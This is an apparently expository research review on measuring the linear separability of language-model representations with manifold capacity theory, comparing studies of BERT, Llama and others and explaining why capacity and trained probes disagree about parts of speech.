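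### Projecting onto a cone

The third estimator handles all the manifolds together. Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024) derived it as part of the GLUE framework in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*. It multiplies each activation vector by its label (+1 or −1) to get a signed point. A readout separates the classes if its output is positive for every signed point.

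All the sums of signed points with weights of zero or more form a cone that starts at the origin. The estimator draws a random vector t, with one standard normal number for each dimension of the activations, finds the closest point to t in the cone, and records that point's squared length. The average over many draws is the critical dimension:

N* = the average over t of ‖Π(t)‖², and α = P/N*

Here Π(t) is the closest point to t in the cone and P is the number of manifolds. Chou, Kim and colleagues use 200 draws, each with a new t and a new choice of labels. If there is only one signed point, the cone is a half-line. Half of the time t points away from it and the projection is zero. The average squared length of the projection is ½, which is the half dimension that a single point uses up.

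This average is the critical dimension because of how the simulation's random projection restricts the readout. A readout of the n projected coordinates is also a readout of the original activations, but it must lie in a random n-dimensional subspace. Separation succeeds when this subspace contains a working readout, meaning one that separates the points. The working readouts also form a cone, and by a result from integral geometry, a random subspace usually meets a cone if their dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the whole space. A cone's dimension here is the average squared length of a random vector's projection onto it. The dimensions of the cone of working readouts and the cone of signed points add up to the full width. The subspace therefore starts to contain working readouts when n exceeds the dimension of the cone of signed points, which is N*.

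This derivation makes no assumption about how the manifolds lie relative to each other. On recordings from animals and people, Chou, Kim and colleagues found that their formula agreed with simulations, while earlier formulas often did not. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* reports that the remaining gap between formula and simulation shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of dimensions, so it should be small in a layer with thousands of dimensions. Chun and colleagues use this estimator for their reasoning experiments.

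GLUE also expresses capacity through three measures, the radius R, the dimension D and the utility Ψ:

α = Ψ(1 + 1/R²)/D

The formula is exact because all three measures are ratios of the same few averages over anchor points and the random vectors t. A study that reports that capacity rose because dimension fell is therefore dividing the change in capacity among its components, and the fall in dimension isn't independent evidence that the classes became easier to separate.

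### The floor for unstructured data

A capacity estimate means little without a baseline from data that have no class structure. Cover's counting theorem implies that each unrelated point requires half a dimension on average, so manifolds of M unrelated points each have a capacity of 2/M.

The experiments of Chun and colleagues have 256 items and two classes, true and false. If the labels were random, the critical dimension would be close to 256/2 = 128 and the capacity close to 2/128, or 0.016. The cone gives the same critical dimension if the 256 signed points are at right angles to each other. Projecting t onto their cone then keeps its positive coordinates and drops the negative ones, which on average leaves 128, half of its squared length. Cover's count doesn't depend on the positions of the points, so this floor on capacity is the same at every layer and every token.

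Mamou and colleagues extended the floor to manifolds of unequal size by averaging M/2 over the manifolds and taking the reciprocal. With 50 points in each manifold, the floor is 0.04. The floor is slightly higher, about 0.047, when words are labelled by their depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, because the four deepest levels occur only 12, 12, 5 and 4 times in the corpus. When they shuffled the labels of real BERT activations, the capacity was close to the floor at every layer.

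They also measured a BERT with random weights. Its embedding layer had word capacities above the floor because each word has a different random vector. Capacity above the floor therefore shows that the labels match some structure in the activations, but that structure may not come from training.

The floor of 2/M applies when plus and minus labels are equally common. Kirsanov and colleagues instead separate one class from the other four, so only a fifth of the points are positive. If the activation vectors also share a large common component, so that they point in roughly the same direction, a readout can use that component as an adjustable threshold. According to Gardner's theory, it can then separate about 2.7 points per dimension instead of 2. For five classes of 100 sentences, this raises the floor from 0.02 to about 0.027. In a design like this, the researcher should shuffle the labels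 and measure the floor directly.

### How many points are enough?

Adding points to a manifold lowers its capacity or leaves it unchanged, because each new point adds a condition the readout must meet. An estimate from 20 points is therefore at least as high as one from 50 points of the same class. The floor falls as points are added, from 0.1 at 20 points to 0.04 at 50 and 0.02 at 100. Chou, Kim and colleagues advise choosing the number of points and the number of recorded units within a range where the results don't change qualitatively, and subsampling every condition to the same numbers before comparing them.

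The model's width matters much less. If we added a thousand zero coordinates to every activation, the cone of signed points would keep its shape, so N* would stay the same. In principle, we can therefore compare capacities for the same sentences in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2,304 dimensions that Kirsanov and colleagues also tested.

Dimension estimates are more sensitive to sample size. Fifty points span at most 49 dimensions, however many the full cloud would occupy. The participation ratio has a bias that we can calculate. For normally distributed clouds, the value from M points is approximately

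1/measured = 1/true + 1/M

With 100 points per class, a true participation ratio of 20 is measured as about 17, and a true ratio of 100 as 50. If the true ratio halves from 100 to 50 between two layers, the measured ratio falls only from 50 to 33. The layers stay in the same order, but the differences between them shrink, especially where the dimension is high. Solving the formula for the true ratio corrects most of the error. The error is negligible for Chun and colleagues' 256 activations, where a measured ratio of 10 implies a true ratio of about 10.4.

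Outliers affect capacity more than they affect averages, because all three estimators require a plane with every point on the correct side. A single mistagged word must be on the wrong tag's side, which may force the readout to use several extra dimensions. The model's own errors can have a similar effect. Chun and colleagues group activations by the true answer to each step, not the model's answer. Their main model gets nearly every step right, but gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave the right final answer for only 200 of the 256 logic puzzles. If its activations reflect its wrong answers, the activations for those steps are in the wrong cloud and lower the capacity. In a variant that hides part of the written reasoning, Chun and colleagues found that steps with lower accuracy also had lower capacity.

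### Comparing the language studies

The three main studies of language models use the same word, capacity, for measurements with different designs.

| | Mamou and colleagues | Kirsanov and colleagues | Chun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 22 to 80 words or tags | 5 sentiments, topics or intents | 2 (a step is true or false) |
| Points per class | 50 | 100 | about 128 |
| Dichotomies | random plus or minus for each class | one class against the rest | true against false |
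| Floor | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.027 | 0.016 |
| Radius | from anchor points, relative to the centre's length | largest distance between two points of a class | not measured |
| Dimension | from anchor points | participation ratio of each class | participation ratio and nearest-neighbour estimate for all activations together |
| Scale of results | mostly divided by the first layer's value | raw, or divided by the value for the sentence without a task prompt | raw |

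A capacity of 0.1 would mean 330 dimensions for 33 parts of speech, 50 for five sentiments and 20 for true and false. That same capacity would be 2.5 times the floor in the first study and more than 6 times the floor in the third. We therefore can't conclude from the raw numbers that one model, or one kind of category, is better separated than another, but we can compare the direction of change across layers, prompts or tokens within one study.

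The geometric measures are even harder to compare. Kirsanov and colleagues chose theirs because the effective radius and dimension are hard to interpret when manifolds are correlated. Their dimension, the participation ratio, weights all points equally, whereas the anchor-based dimension depends on the points that a separating plane would touch. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* presents this dependence as the main advantage of GLUE. If a cloud loses variance in directions that don't matter for separation, its participation ratio falls but its capacity hardly changes.

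The two radii can move in opposite directions. The radius defined by the largest pairwise distance depends on only two points and is measured in the activations' own units. If all the vectors in a layer doubled in length, this radius would double, but capacity and the anchor-based radius would stay the same. A report that the radius fell in BERT and rose in a prompted model may therefore reflect vector growth, which is worth checking first.

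Studies also differ in how they average token vectors, which is easy to miss. Mamou and colleagues average the vectors of a word's pieces. Kirsanov and colleagues average over all the tokens of a sentence in one analysis and use only the last token in another. If the variation between tokens were independent, averaging 16 of them would divide its standard deviation by four. This may explain part of any gap in capacity between sentence averages and last tokens.

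Definitions vary even within GLUE. Chou, Kim and colleagues measure the alignment between classes as an average of signed products, so positive and negative values can cancel, whereas *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* takes absolute values first. Papers also disagree on whether high axis alignment lowers capacity, as *Two Speeds of Learning* states, or raises it, as Chou, Kim and colleagues state. The calculation for correlated balls, described earlier, supports the second view.

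In most of their plots, Mamou and colleagues divide capacity by its value at the first layer. This puts different kinds of label on one scale, but it hides how large the effects are. A rise from 0.04 to 0.06 and a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 both appear as 1.5, although the first reduces the dimensions needed per class by about 8 and the second by less than 1. Normalising also hides how close capacity is to the floor. In one of their tables for part-of-speech tags, a normalised capacity of 0.61 corresponds to a raw value of 0.09, about twice the floor for 50 points, but a reader who sees only the normalised value can't tell whether capacity has fallen to the floor.

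### Does capacity avoid the problems of probes?

Chun and colleagues argue that N* has a single value for a given set of labelled activations, because it doesn't depend on the training choices that affect a probe's score. Two researchers with the same activations will get the same N* up to sampling error, but may get different scores if they train their own probes. The floor also accounts for how easy it is to separate points in high-dimensional space. If a plane separates the 256 activations after projection to 64 dimensions, chance is a poor explanation, because a plane could do that for fewer than one in a quadrillion random labellings.

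The researcher still has to choose the layer, token, labels, dichotomies and number of points, and whether to subtract the mean activation. Capacity depends on all of these choices. The mean can matter because the planes in these estimators pass through the origin, so if all activations share a large common vector, the readout has to be nearly perpendicular to it. This adds about one dimension to N*. For two very tight classes, N* rises from about 0.5 to about 1.5 and capacity falls from 4 to 1.3. For wide clouds that need 100 dimensions, one more makes no practical difference.

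Capacity needs no test set, but it describes only the sampled points, whereas a probe's accuracy on fresh sentences estimates how well its plane works on text it was not fitted to. Capacity is also no better than a probe at showing which feature separates the classes. If true and false steps differed in some detail of the text before the measured token, both methods would pick up that detail. Chun and colleagues reduce this risk by measuring just before the model writes the answer.

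Capacity counts only linear separation, and even for linear information it measures something different from a probe. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network*, which applies GLUE to recordings of neurons, explains that capacity measures how many randomly chosen dimensions a readout needs, not what an optimal decoder with access to every neuron can achieve.

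Suppose the activations for true and false differ by a small, fixed amount along one axis, and vary strongly along 50 other axes for reasons unrelated to the answer. A probe that finds the one axis scores 100%. After a random projection, every coordinate mixes the useful axis with the other 50, and the readout needs about 50 dimensions to cancel them out, so the capacity is about 0.04, only two and a half times the floor. But a transformer layer doesn't read the residual stream through random projections. If its weights have learned to pick out the useful axis, it can use the answer as easily as if the capacity were high.

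## Do words and parts of speech become easier to separate in deeper layers?

*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, the 2020 study that brought manifold capacity to transformers, mainly found that words and parts of speech become easier to separate in deeper layers when the model has to predict a hidden word, but not when the word is visible. Capacity rose with depth for hidden words. For visible words, the capacity of the word manifolds started high and dropped steeply, while the part-of-speech manifolds lost less. Most of this follows from how BERT-type models learn.

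### Five models and five kinds of label

Mamou and colleagues used BERT and four other models from 2018 and 2019. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained for longer on more text. ALBERT uses the same weights at every layer, and DistilBERT has half of BERT's layers and was trained to imitate it. The first GPT is a decoder-only model, like nearly all large language models since. These models are small by present standards. The base version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 8B, itself a small model now, has 8 billion.

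Besides the 80 words and 33 part-of-speech tags, they labelled tokens in three other ways. The 61 semantic tags sort words by what they contribute to the meaning of a sentence. The Penn Treebank gives "every" and "no" the same determiner tag, whereas a semantic scheme can treat "every" as a universal quantifier and "no" as a negation. Named-entity labels mark names, such as those of people, organisations and places. Dependency depth counts the steps from a word up to the root of the sentence's grammatical tree. In "they will close the factory", "close" is the root, "they", "will" and "factory" are one step below it, and "the" is two steps below because it attaches to "factory".

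These labels differ in how well the word alone predicts them. The word label is the word itself. Depth in the parse tree is nearly independent of the word, since "the" can occur at almost any depth. Part of speech is in between, because most English words nearly always have the same tag, but a minority, such as "close", have several.

They repeated the analysis five times, with 50 instances per label each time. They computed the capacity, radius, dimension and centre correlation of the manifolds at each layer, mostly with the mean-field formula. Fifty unrelated points need 25 dimensions, so 33 tags without any structure would need 825, more than BERT has.

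### Hidden words and visible words

We can record BERT's vector for "close" in "they will close the factory" in two ways. In unmasked extraction, we give BERT the intact sentence and take the vector at the position of "close". In masked extraction, we replace "close" with BERT's marker for a missing word and take the vector at the marker's position. We still assign this vector to the manifold for "close" and to the verb manifold, although the word was not in the input. The vector contains what BERT can infer from "they will" and "the factory".

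A masked word's vector contains no information about the word when it enters the first layer, whereas the vectors for the 50 unmasked instances of "close" are already very tightly clustered and far from the clusters of most other words.

On masked tokens, Mamou and colleagues found that capacity rose through the layers, while the manifolds' radius, dimension and centre correlation all fell. According to the theory, each of those three changes should raise capacity. The centres nearly coincide at the bottom of the network because every masked word has nearly the same vector there. They become less correlated as context moves masked verbs one way and masked prepositions another.

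The three effects differ in size. In the earlier example with a radius of 1 and 10 dimensions, removing a centre correlation of 0.5 raises capacity by only about a quarter, much less than halving the dimension does. So if capacity rises by much more than a quarter, the centres alone are unlikely to be responsible.

On unmasked tokens the trend was the opposite, with word capacity starting high and dropping steeply with depth. We should expect this, because each layer adds information from the neighbouring words, which differ from sentence to sentence, and so spreads out the representations of each word.

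Part-of-speech capacity dropped too, but less. The noun cloud starts out wide because "factory", "race" and "trading" each have their own vector, so its capacity has less room to fall. Nouns also tend to appear near similar kinds of words, so adding information about context can pull "factory" and "race" towards each other, which helps keep capacity up. Mamou and colleagues report that untangling was especially clear for ambiguous words such as "close", whose tags can only be separated by context.

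Most of their plots show capacity as a fraction of its value at the first layer, which makes these two drops easy to misread. If word capacity fell from 1.0 to 0.3 and part-of-speech capacity from 0.15 to 0.09, the word curve would drop by 70% and the part-of-speech curve by 40%. But words would still be easier to separate in the last layer, where their capacity would be more than three times that of parts of speech.

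A sentence about word manifolds in the paper's supplement describes the opposite trend from the rest of the paper. It looks like a mistake.

### What the training objective explains

BERT is trained without part-of-speech labels, and its loss is computed directly on only the 15% of tokens that it has to predict. Training replaces 80% of these with a mask token and 10% with a random word, and leaves the other 10% unchanged.

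At a masked position, the unembedding has to give the missing word a high score, so the vectors for masked instances of "close" must lie on the correct side of the plane for "close". The rise in word-manifold capacity at masked positions is therefore almost a direct result of the training objective.

At a visible position, by contrast, the model rarely has to predict a word, so the vector there affects the model's score mostly through what other positions take from it by attention. Copying the visible word to the output is also unreliable, because when the model does have to predict a word at a visible position, the word shown there is wrong half the time. Training therefore doesn't reward keeping the clouds for individual words tight.

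*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) tested this kind of explanation before anyone had measured capacity in a transformer, and Mamou and colleagues cite it. Voita, Sennrich and Titov trained models with the same architecture, data and starting weights on three different objectives: filling in hidden words, predicting the next word, and translating. Any difference between the models must therefore come from the objective.

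To measure how much a layer's vector reveals about a word, one study collected 5 million vectors for the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted them into 10,000 clusters. It then estimated the mutual information between the cluster and the word, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

In the next-word model, information about the current word fell from layer to layer. In the translation model it fell much more slowly, probably because translation depends on the exact identity of each word. In the model that fills in hidden words, information about a visible word fell at first and then partly recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call these two phases context encoding and token reconstruction. At positions where a random word had replaced the correct one, information about the input word fell with depth while information about the correct word rose.

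This fits both trends in capacity. The rise at hidden positions corresponds to the growth of information about the output, and the fall at visible positions to the loss of information about the input. The late recovery fits less well, since Mamou and colleagues report a steep drop in word capacity at visible positions. But the two measures can give different results. A clustering method can detect a word's identity when its vectors form several separate clumps, one per type of context. The same arrangement would have a low capacity, because a plane has to get all of those clumps on one side.

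Voita and colleagues compared the models' layers using a correlation method that ignores rotations and other linear changes. Representations differed much more between models trained on different objectives than between two runs with the same objective and different random starting weights. The translation model and the hidden-word model were also more alike than either was to the next-word model. Results from BERT, a hidden-word model, may therefore not carry over to current systems, which are next-word models.

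None of the training objectives here involve parts of speech, so the rise in part-of-speech capacity at hidden positions is emergent in the sense that Stephenson and colleagues used for words in Deep Speech 2. I would be careful about taking this as evidence of grammatical abstraction, though.

Words with the same tag occur in similar contexts, so a model that learns to predict individual words will place hidden verbs near one another even without a general notion of a verb. Capacity for tags would therefore rise whether or not the model has such a notion.

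### Exceptions and controls

Dependency depth and named entities did not follow the general pattern. The vector for "the" carries almost no information about the word's depth in the dependency tree, so a visible position has little depth information to lose. A hidden word's depth doesn't determine the word either, so the model can predict words without sorting positions by depth. The deepest levels also have very few instances. For named entities, a single class contains many names that the model has to tell apart when it predicts them, and the same name can be a person in one sentence and a company in the next.

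Capacity stayed near the floor when Mamou and colleagues shuffled the labels, so the trends aren't a general drift in the shape of the activations. The BERT with random weights shows that the high starting capacity for visible words is largely not a result of training, because any network that assigns one vector per word would have it. At hidden positions, every word gets the same marker, so the lookup table can't help separate them, and the rise in capacity there is better evidence of something learned.

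A recording doesn't contain a ready-made vector for each word, so a speech model has to construct word categories from evidence, much as BERT does when a word is hidden. Word capacity rose with depth in both cases. Stephenson and colleagues also found that the correlation between the manifolds' centres grew through the layers of speech networks with random weights, so depth alone doesn't separate categories. Training reduced this correlation considerably.

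### Fine-tuning on the labels

If the training objective determines which manifolds a model separates, then training BERT to predict parts of speech should raise the capacity of its part-of-speech manifolds. Mamou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on this task and measured capacity at five checkpoints. Capacity rose from 0.090 to 0.236, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.04 to 0.87. The Pearson correlation between capacity and F1 across the checkpoints was 0.93.

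At the start of fine-tuning, when capacity is 0.090, the 33 tags need about 367 random dimensions, or 11 per tag. By the end, when capacity is 0.236, they need about 140, or a little over 4 per tag. BERT's 768 dimensions therefore have room for about 69 tag clouds at the start and 181 at the end.

A part-of-speech capacity of 0.09 is 0.61 of the first layer's value, so the first layer's capacity is about 0.15. The 33 tags therefore need about 224 dimensions in the first layer, compared with 367 at a capacity of 0.09. That difference is substantial, but both figures are far below the 825 dimensions that shuffled tags would need.

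An F1 score of 0.04 is roughly what guessing would produce, yet capacity at that point was already more than twice the floor. This is probably because the output layer for the new task starts with random weights, and F1 depends on both that layer and the representation, whereas capacity depends only on the representation. Much of the early gain in F1 may therefore come from the output layer learning to use distinctions that were already there, though the rise in capacity shows that the representation changed too.

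The correlation of 0.93 is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only five checkpoints in a single training run. With five points, the usual 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.27 to 0.996, and any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate. The experiment makes it credible that capacity follows a model's ability to use a category while the model is learning it. It doesn't establish how well capacity predicts performance across different models or across the layers of one model.

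### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated these measurements on a newer model. Chun and colleagues (2026) call the use of capacity theory on large language models "nascent" and name only two earlier examples. One is the study by Mamou and colleagues, which they describe as an analysis of static word embeddings, although the vectors it analysed change with the sentence. The other is by Kirsanov and colleagues, whose classes are whole sentences. It is therefore unknown whether the capacity of word manifolds falls with depth in Llama or Qwen, and the closest evidence comes from other measures.

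In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes at every layer of 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. One set predicted a word's lexeme, the dictionary entry that "walk" and "walked" share. The other predicted its inflection, such as past tense or plural. None of the words were masked.

In English, linear probe accuracy for lexemes started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth in every model family. It fell most in models that read in both directions, such as BERT, and least in decoder-only models with more than 5 billion parameters. Accuracy for inflection stayed at about 0.9 to 1.0 throughout. Mamou and colleagues also found that word identity fades faster than grammar. The same pattern held outside English, though unevenly. Lexeme accuracy dropped from 0.95 to 0.25 in Turkish but remained between 0.6 and 0.8 in the later layers for Russian and Chinese.

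Li and Subramani concede that task difficulty could explain part of the gap, because there are many more lexemes than inflectional categories and rare words cause most of the errors. They also trained the same probes on random labels, one for each word form. For lexemes, these probes did almost as well as those trained on the real labels at every depth, which suggests that the high early accuracy mostly reflects a lookup of the word. This agrees with the result for BERT with random weights, whose word manifolds were separable without any training.

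Their results over the course of training support the same conclusion. In OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, which both have public intermediate checkpoints, lexeme accuracy was highest early in training and tended to decline afterwards. Inflection was already easy to read at the first checkpoints and stayed that way. As a model gets better at predicting the next word, the identity of the current word seems to become harder to read from its representations, much as Voita and colleagues found across layers.

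*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) compared the embedding layer of Llama 3 8B with layer 30, near the top. A linear probe for 17 part-of-speech tags reached an accuracy of 0.88 at the embedding layer and 0.92 at layer 30. Most of the information about a word's tag is thus available from the word alone, and 30 layers of context remove about a third of the remaining errors. Two layers are too few to establish a trend, and accuracy could have peaked anywhere between them, but there is no sign that this modern decoder-only model loses part-of-speech information with depth.

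They also broke the layer-30 activations down with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a set of about 131,000. Just 498 features were enough to classify the tags almost as well as the full set. Closed classes such as determiners and pronouns needed few features each, while open classes such as nouns and verbs needed more. Features for nouns were also active on verbs with the same form, as in "the drink" and "to drink".

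A single capacity value for 33 tags averages over clouds of very unequal width, and a few wide open-class clouds can lower it. Bondielli and colleagues attribute much of the difference in width to vocabulary, since a class with only a few fixed forms can be compact without any abstraction.

In a decoder-only model, the counterpart of a hidden word is the next word, which the model must predict. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, took activations near the top of 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and grouped them by the next token. In every model except a degenerate GPT-2 XL, 79% to 91% of the variance was between contexts with the same next token, 4% to 13% was between tokens in the same broad category, and 4% to 12% was between categories.

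These shares barely changed as the models' parameter count grew a hundredfold. They allow a rough estimate of the clouds' size, from which capacity can be estimated. If 79% to 91% of the variance lies within the clouds, a typical cloud's radius is about two to three times the distance of its centre from the overall mean. At that size, the capacity is roughly 1.1 to 1.3 divided by the effective dimension. Shrinking the radius slightly would barely raise capacity, so any untangling of next-word manifolds must come mostly from the clouds spreading over fewer directions that matter for the readout.

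Abrahao argues that the variation within these large clouds stores context, and proves for categories of two tokens that a model must keep a minimum amount of spread if the choice between them depends on context. Image classifiers can shrink each class almost to a point in the last phase of training, but a language model that did so would lose information it needs. In Pythia, the share of variance between categories rose to 15% to 21% within the first thousand training steps, fell to 5% to 7% by mid-training, and then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes. The models kept improving at prediction throughout. A better language model can therefore have less pronounced categories, at least by this measure.

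Repeating the work of Mamou and colleagues on current models would also require accounting for very large activations. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, Li and Subramani found activations as large as 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B, and a few directions accounted for nearly all of the variance. They saw variance concentrate similarly in GPT-2 and Pythia, then spread out again in the last layers. A huge coordinate common to all words makes the manifold centres look almost perfectly correlated, while one that occurs in only some words stretches their clouds enormously. Either would distort the radius, the dimension and the mean-field capacity, so an estimator that allows for correlated manifolds, such as the one from GLUE, would be safer.

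## Why did trained probes and capacity disagree about parts of speech?

For visible words in BERT, part-of-speech capacity falls with depth. But a year earlier, *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) had reported that linear probes, trained on each layer of several language models, tagged words more accurately from BERT's deeper layers than from its first ones. Mamou and colleagues measured capacity in the same 12-layer BERT and also took their tags from the Penn Treebank, so neither the model nor the labels can explain the difference.

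The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent.

| Model | Embedding layer | Layer 1 | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base (12 layers) | 89.99 | 93.80 | 96.95 (layer 6) | 96.09 |
| BERT large (24 layers) | 89.84 | 92.58 | 96.73 (layers 13 and 14) | 92.60 |
| First GPT (12 layers) | 89.54 | 93.32 | 93.82 (layers 4 and 5) | 92.18 |

A probe on the embedding layer already gets about 90% accuracy because most words have one usual tag. In BERT base, the probe makes half as many errors at layer 6 as at layer 1 and then gets slightly worse. In BERT large, it does no better at the last layer than at the first. In GPT, probe accuracy and capacity both fall from layer 1 to layer 12. The clear disagreement is in BERT base, where accuracy rises by more than two points between those layers while capacity falls by roughly 40%.

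### The size of the training set

To find the cause, Mamou and colleagues trained support vector machines, which are classifiers that use the plane with the widest margin, on their own vectors. They trained one for each tag against all the others. They measured the signed distance from each of the tag's vectors to the plane, then divided it by the distance between the centre of those vectors and the centre of the rest. A positive distance means the vector is on the correct side.

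When probes were trained on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%, the share of vectors on the correct side rose with depth, as in the earlier probe study. With 10% for training and 90% for testing, the share fell with depth. For hidden words, it rose with depth under both splits, as capacity did.

If the probes used the same 50 instances per tag as the capacity analysis, the classifier had about 40 training examples of each tag in the first case and five in the second. A classifier can learn a lot from five determiners at layer 1, where every "the" has nearly the same vector. By layer 12, the vector for each "the" also reflects the sentence it appears in, so a classifier needs more examples to find what the determiners still have in common.

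*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) constructs a similar case, in which the label depends on some combination of d input bits. One representation gives the label directly but is wrong a fixed share of the time, and another gives the raw bits. The noisy label gives better predictions when there are far fewer than d examples, but with far more than d, a classifier can learn the rule from the bits and make no errors. Layer 1 of BERT resembles the noisy label, since a word alone predicts its tag about nine times in ten. Later layers contain more of the context needed to tag the remaining cases, but a classifier needs more examples to use it.

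The 80/20 split matches the earlier study only loosely, because Liu and colleagues describe it for a different probe, which predicts neighbouring words rather than tags. The number of examples per tag probably matters more than the ratio. The share that Mamou and colleagues report also counts only the vectors the classifier misses, not those it wrongly includes.

Even under the 80/20 split, the share of visible words on the correct side of the probe's plane rose with depth, while their typical distance from the plane shrank towards zero. Probe accuracy reflects only the share on the correct side. Capacity is sensitive to the shrinking distance, because it depends on how much room the clouds leave for a plane.

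### Words with several tags

If context helps the probe, the effect should be strongest for words whose tag depends on context. Mamou and colleagues built part-of-speech manifolds from only 25 words, each of which occurs with at least three tags. The words include "cut", "back", "half", "up", "expected" and "close", which occurs as a noun, verb, adjective and adverb.

Capacity for these manifolds rose with depth, while their radius, dimension and centre correlation fell. For randomly sampled words, capacity fell with depth. The gain was largest in the middle layers, where the probe on BERT base also peaked. Mamou and colleagues suggest that the top layers lose some of the gain because BERT finally has to predict the word's identity, which pulls the different uses of a word back together.

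The choice of words partly explains the rise in capacity. At the embedding layer, the noun "close" and the verb "close" have the same vector apart from position, so the noun and verb clouds contain nearly the same points and capacity has little room to fall. The rise is still informative because each cloud pools many words. The noun cloud contains "call", "face" and "pay" as well as "close", and a plane has to put all of them on one side. If context had moved the noun and verb uses of each word apart in a direction specific to that word, capacity would have risen much less. The shift from verb to noun must therefore be partly shared across words.

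However, the test uses only 25 words, which cover 13 tags instead of 33. "Half" is the only one that can be a determiner, so the determiner cloud contains a single word. The plots also show capacity only relative to the first layer, so the rise may be small in absolute terms.

### Closed and open classes

The second analysis compares closed classes, which have a small, nearly fixed set of members, with open classes, which keep gaining new ones. Mamou and colleagues found that closed classes start out well separated and become more tangled with depth, as their radius and dimension grow and their capacity drops. Open classes start out tangled and barely change.

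This largely repeats the result for word manifolds. The Penn Treebank has one tag just for "to", another for "whose", and another for "there" in sentences like "there is a problem". The cloud for such a tag is the cloud for a single word, so it spreads out with depth as other word clouds do.

The overall fall in capacity corresponds to an increase of about 143 in the number of dimensions the 33 tags need, from about 224 at the first layer to about 367 at the last. If the open classes hardly changed, the 16 or so closed classes account for nearly all of that increase, or about nine extra dimensions each.

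Mamou and colleagues also compared the relative change in capacity between layers 1 and 12 with the number of distinct words in each class. They found that, for both part-of-speech and semantic tags, capacity fell less and radius and dimension grew less in classes with more distinct words. They take this as evidence that context counteracts the spreading most in classes with many words. Another possible explanation is that a class of 50 different nouns starts closer to the minimum capacity than a class of 50 copies of "to", so its capacity has less room to fall. Dividing by the first layer's value doesn't remove that difference.

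The two lists of tags also need small corrections. Foreign words appear in both, and the closed list includes numerals, even though there are infinitely many of them.

### Does the explanation hold?

According to Mamou and colleagues, capacity falls with depth because the clouds, averaged over all words, spread out. Different tags of the same word also move apart, which helps the probe.

The closed-class results support the first half of this explanation well. The second half rests on the ambiguous-word experiment and a set of plots that project the vectors onto their main directions of variance. At the first layer, the words are far apart and the vectors for each word's different tags overlap. In later layers, the tags of each word separate while the word's whole cloud of vectors grows. These plots illustrate the idea, but they cover only a few words in two dimensions, so they can't show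 how general it is.

If the explanation is right, nearly all of the probe's gain in accuracy between layers 1 and 6 should come from words with more than one possible tag. Scoring the probe separately on ambiguous and unambiguous words at each layer would test this directly, but Mamou and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The best independent evidence comes from Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021). *Conditional probing* compares a probe trained on a word's embedding alone with one trained on the embedding joined to the vector from a deeper layer. The difference in performance measures what the deeper layer adds to the embedding. That difference doesn't shrink when the deeper layer drops information the embedding contains, because the second probe can still get it from the embedding.

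In RoBERTa, one of the models in the capacity study, an ordinary comparison with the embedding showed part-of-speech information declining in the later layers. The new conditional method showed that the information that context added stayed available much deeper into the network, and only the part already in the embedding decayed. The effect was similar in ELMo, a 2018 model built from recurrent networks. The ordinary comparison gave 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2, and the conditional one narrowed the gap, giving 0.22 and 0.20.

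This fits the account of Mamou and colleagues well. Information from the word itself fades in the later layers while information from context remains, so a measure that mixes the two can rise or fall. The disagreement was also not simply between probes and geometry. Hewitt and colleagues scored their probes in bits, which rewards confidence as well as correct answers, and by that score an ordinary probe on RoBERTa declined in the later layers too.

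### What each measure rewards

A trained probe can use all 768 dimensions of BERT base and learn which directions separate the tags. Capacity measures how few random dimensions would be enough to separate them. That number is much higher at the last layer than at the first, so the representation has become less efficient, but it is still well below the 768 dimensions available to a probe. Both results can therefore hold for the same vectors, and a fall in capacity doesn't imply that a probe can no longer identify some of the tags.

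The two measures also weight the data differently. Accuracy counts every test word once, so common words dominate. The probe presumably gets "the" and "to" right at every layer, so their clouds can spread a good deal without lowering accuracy. It can improve only on words it gets wrong at the embedding layer. Capacity gives every tag 50 points, so "whose" counts as much as all the singular nouns together, and spreading in a few small classes pulls down the average. This difference probably explains much of the conflict. Weighting the tags by their frequency in text when estimating capacity would test that.

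Third, the probe needs only one plane per tag, while capacity averages over random groupings of tags. These groupings can become harder to separate if the layers draw related tags together.

The disagreement goes away when the model is trained to predict the tags. After Mamou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on part-of-speech tagging, capacity for visible words rose from layer to layer instead of falling. Fine-tuning changed little for hidden words.

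### What does probe accuracy show?

The dispute over BERT is part of a longer argument about probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "close" might always be a determiner. The language model can help with this task only by revealing which word it is, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

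On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real tags but 92.8% on random ones, which showed that it was far more able to memorise. With the hidden layer reduced to ten units, it scored 97.2% on real tags and 80.6% on random ones. Training on fewer sentences also limited memorisation, but dropout, the usual way of restraining probes, did not do so consistently.

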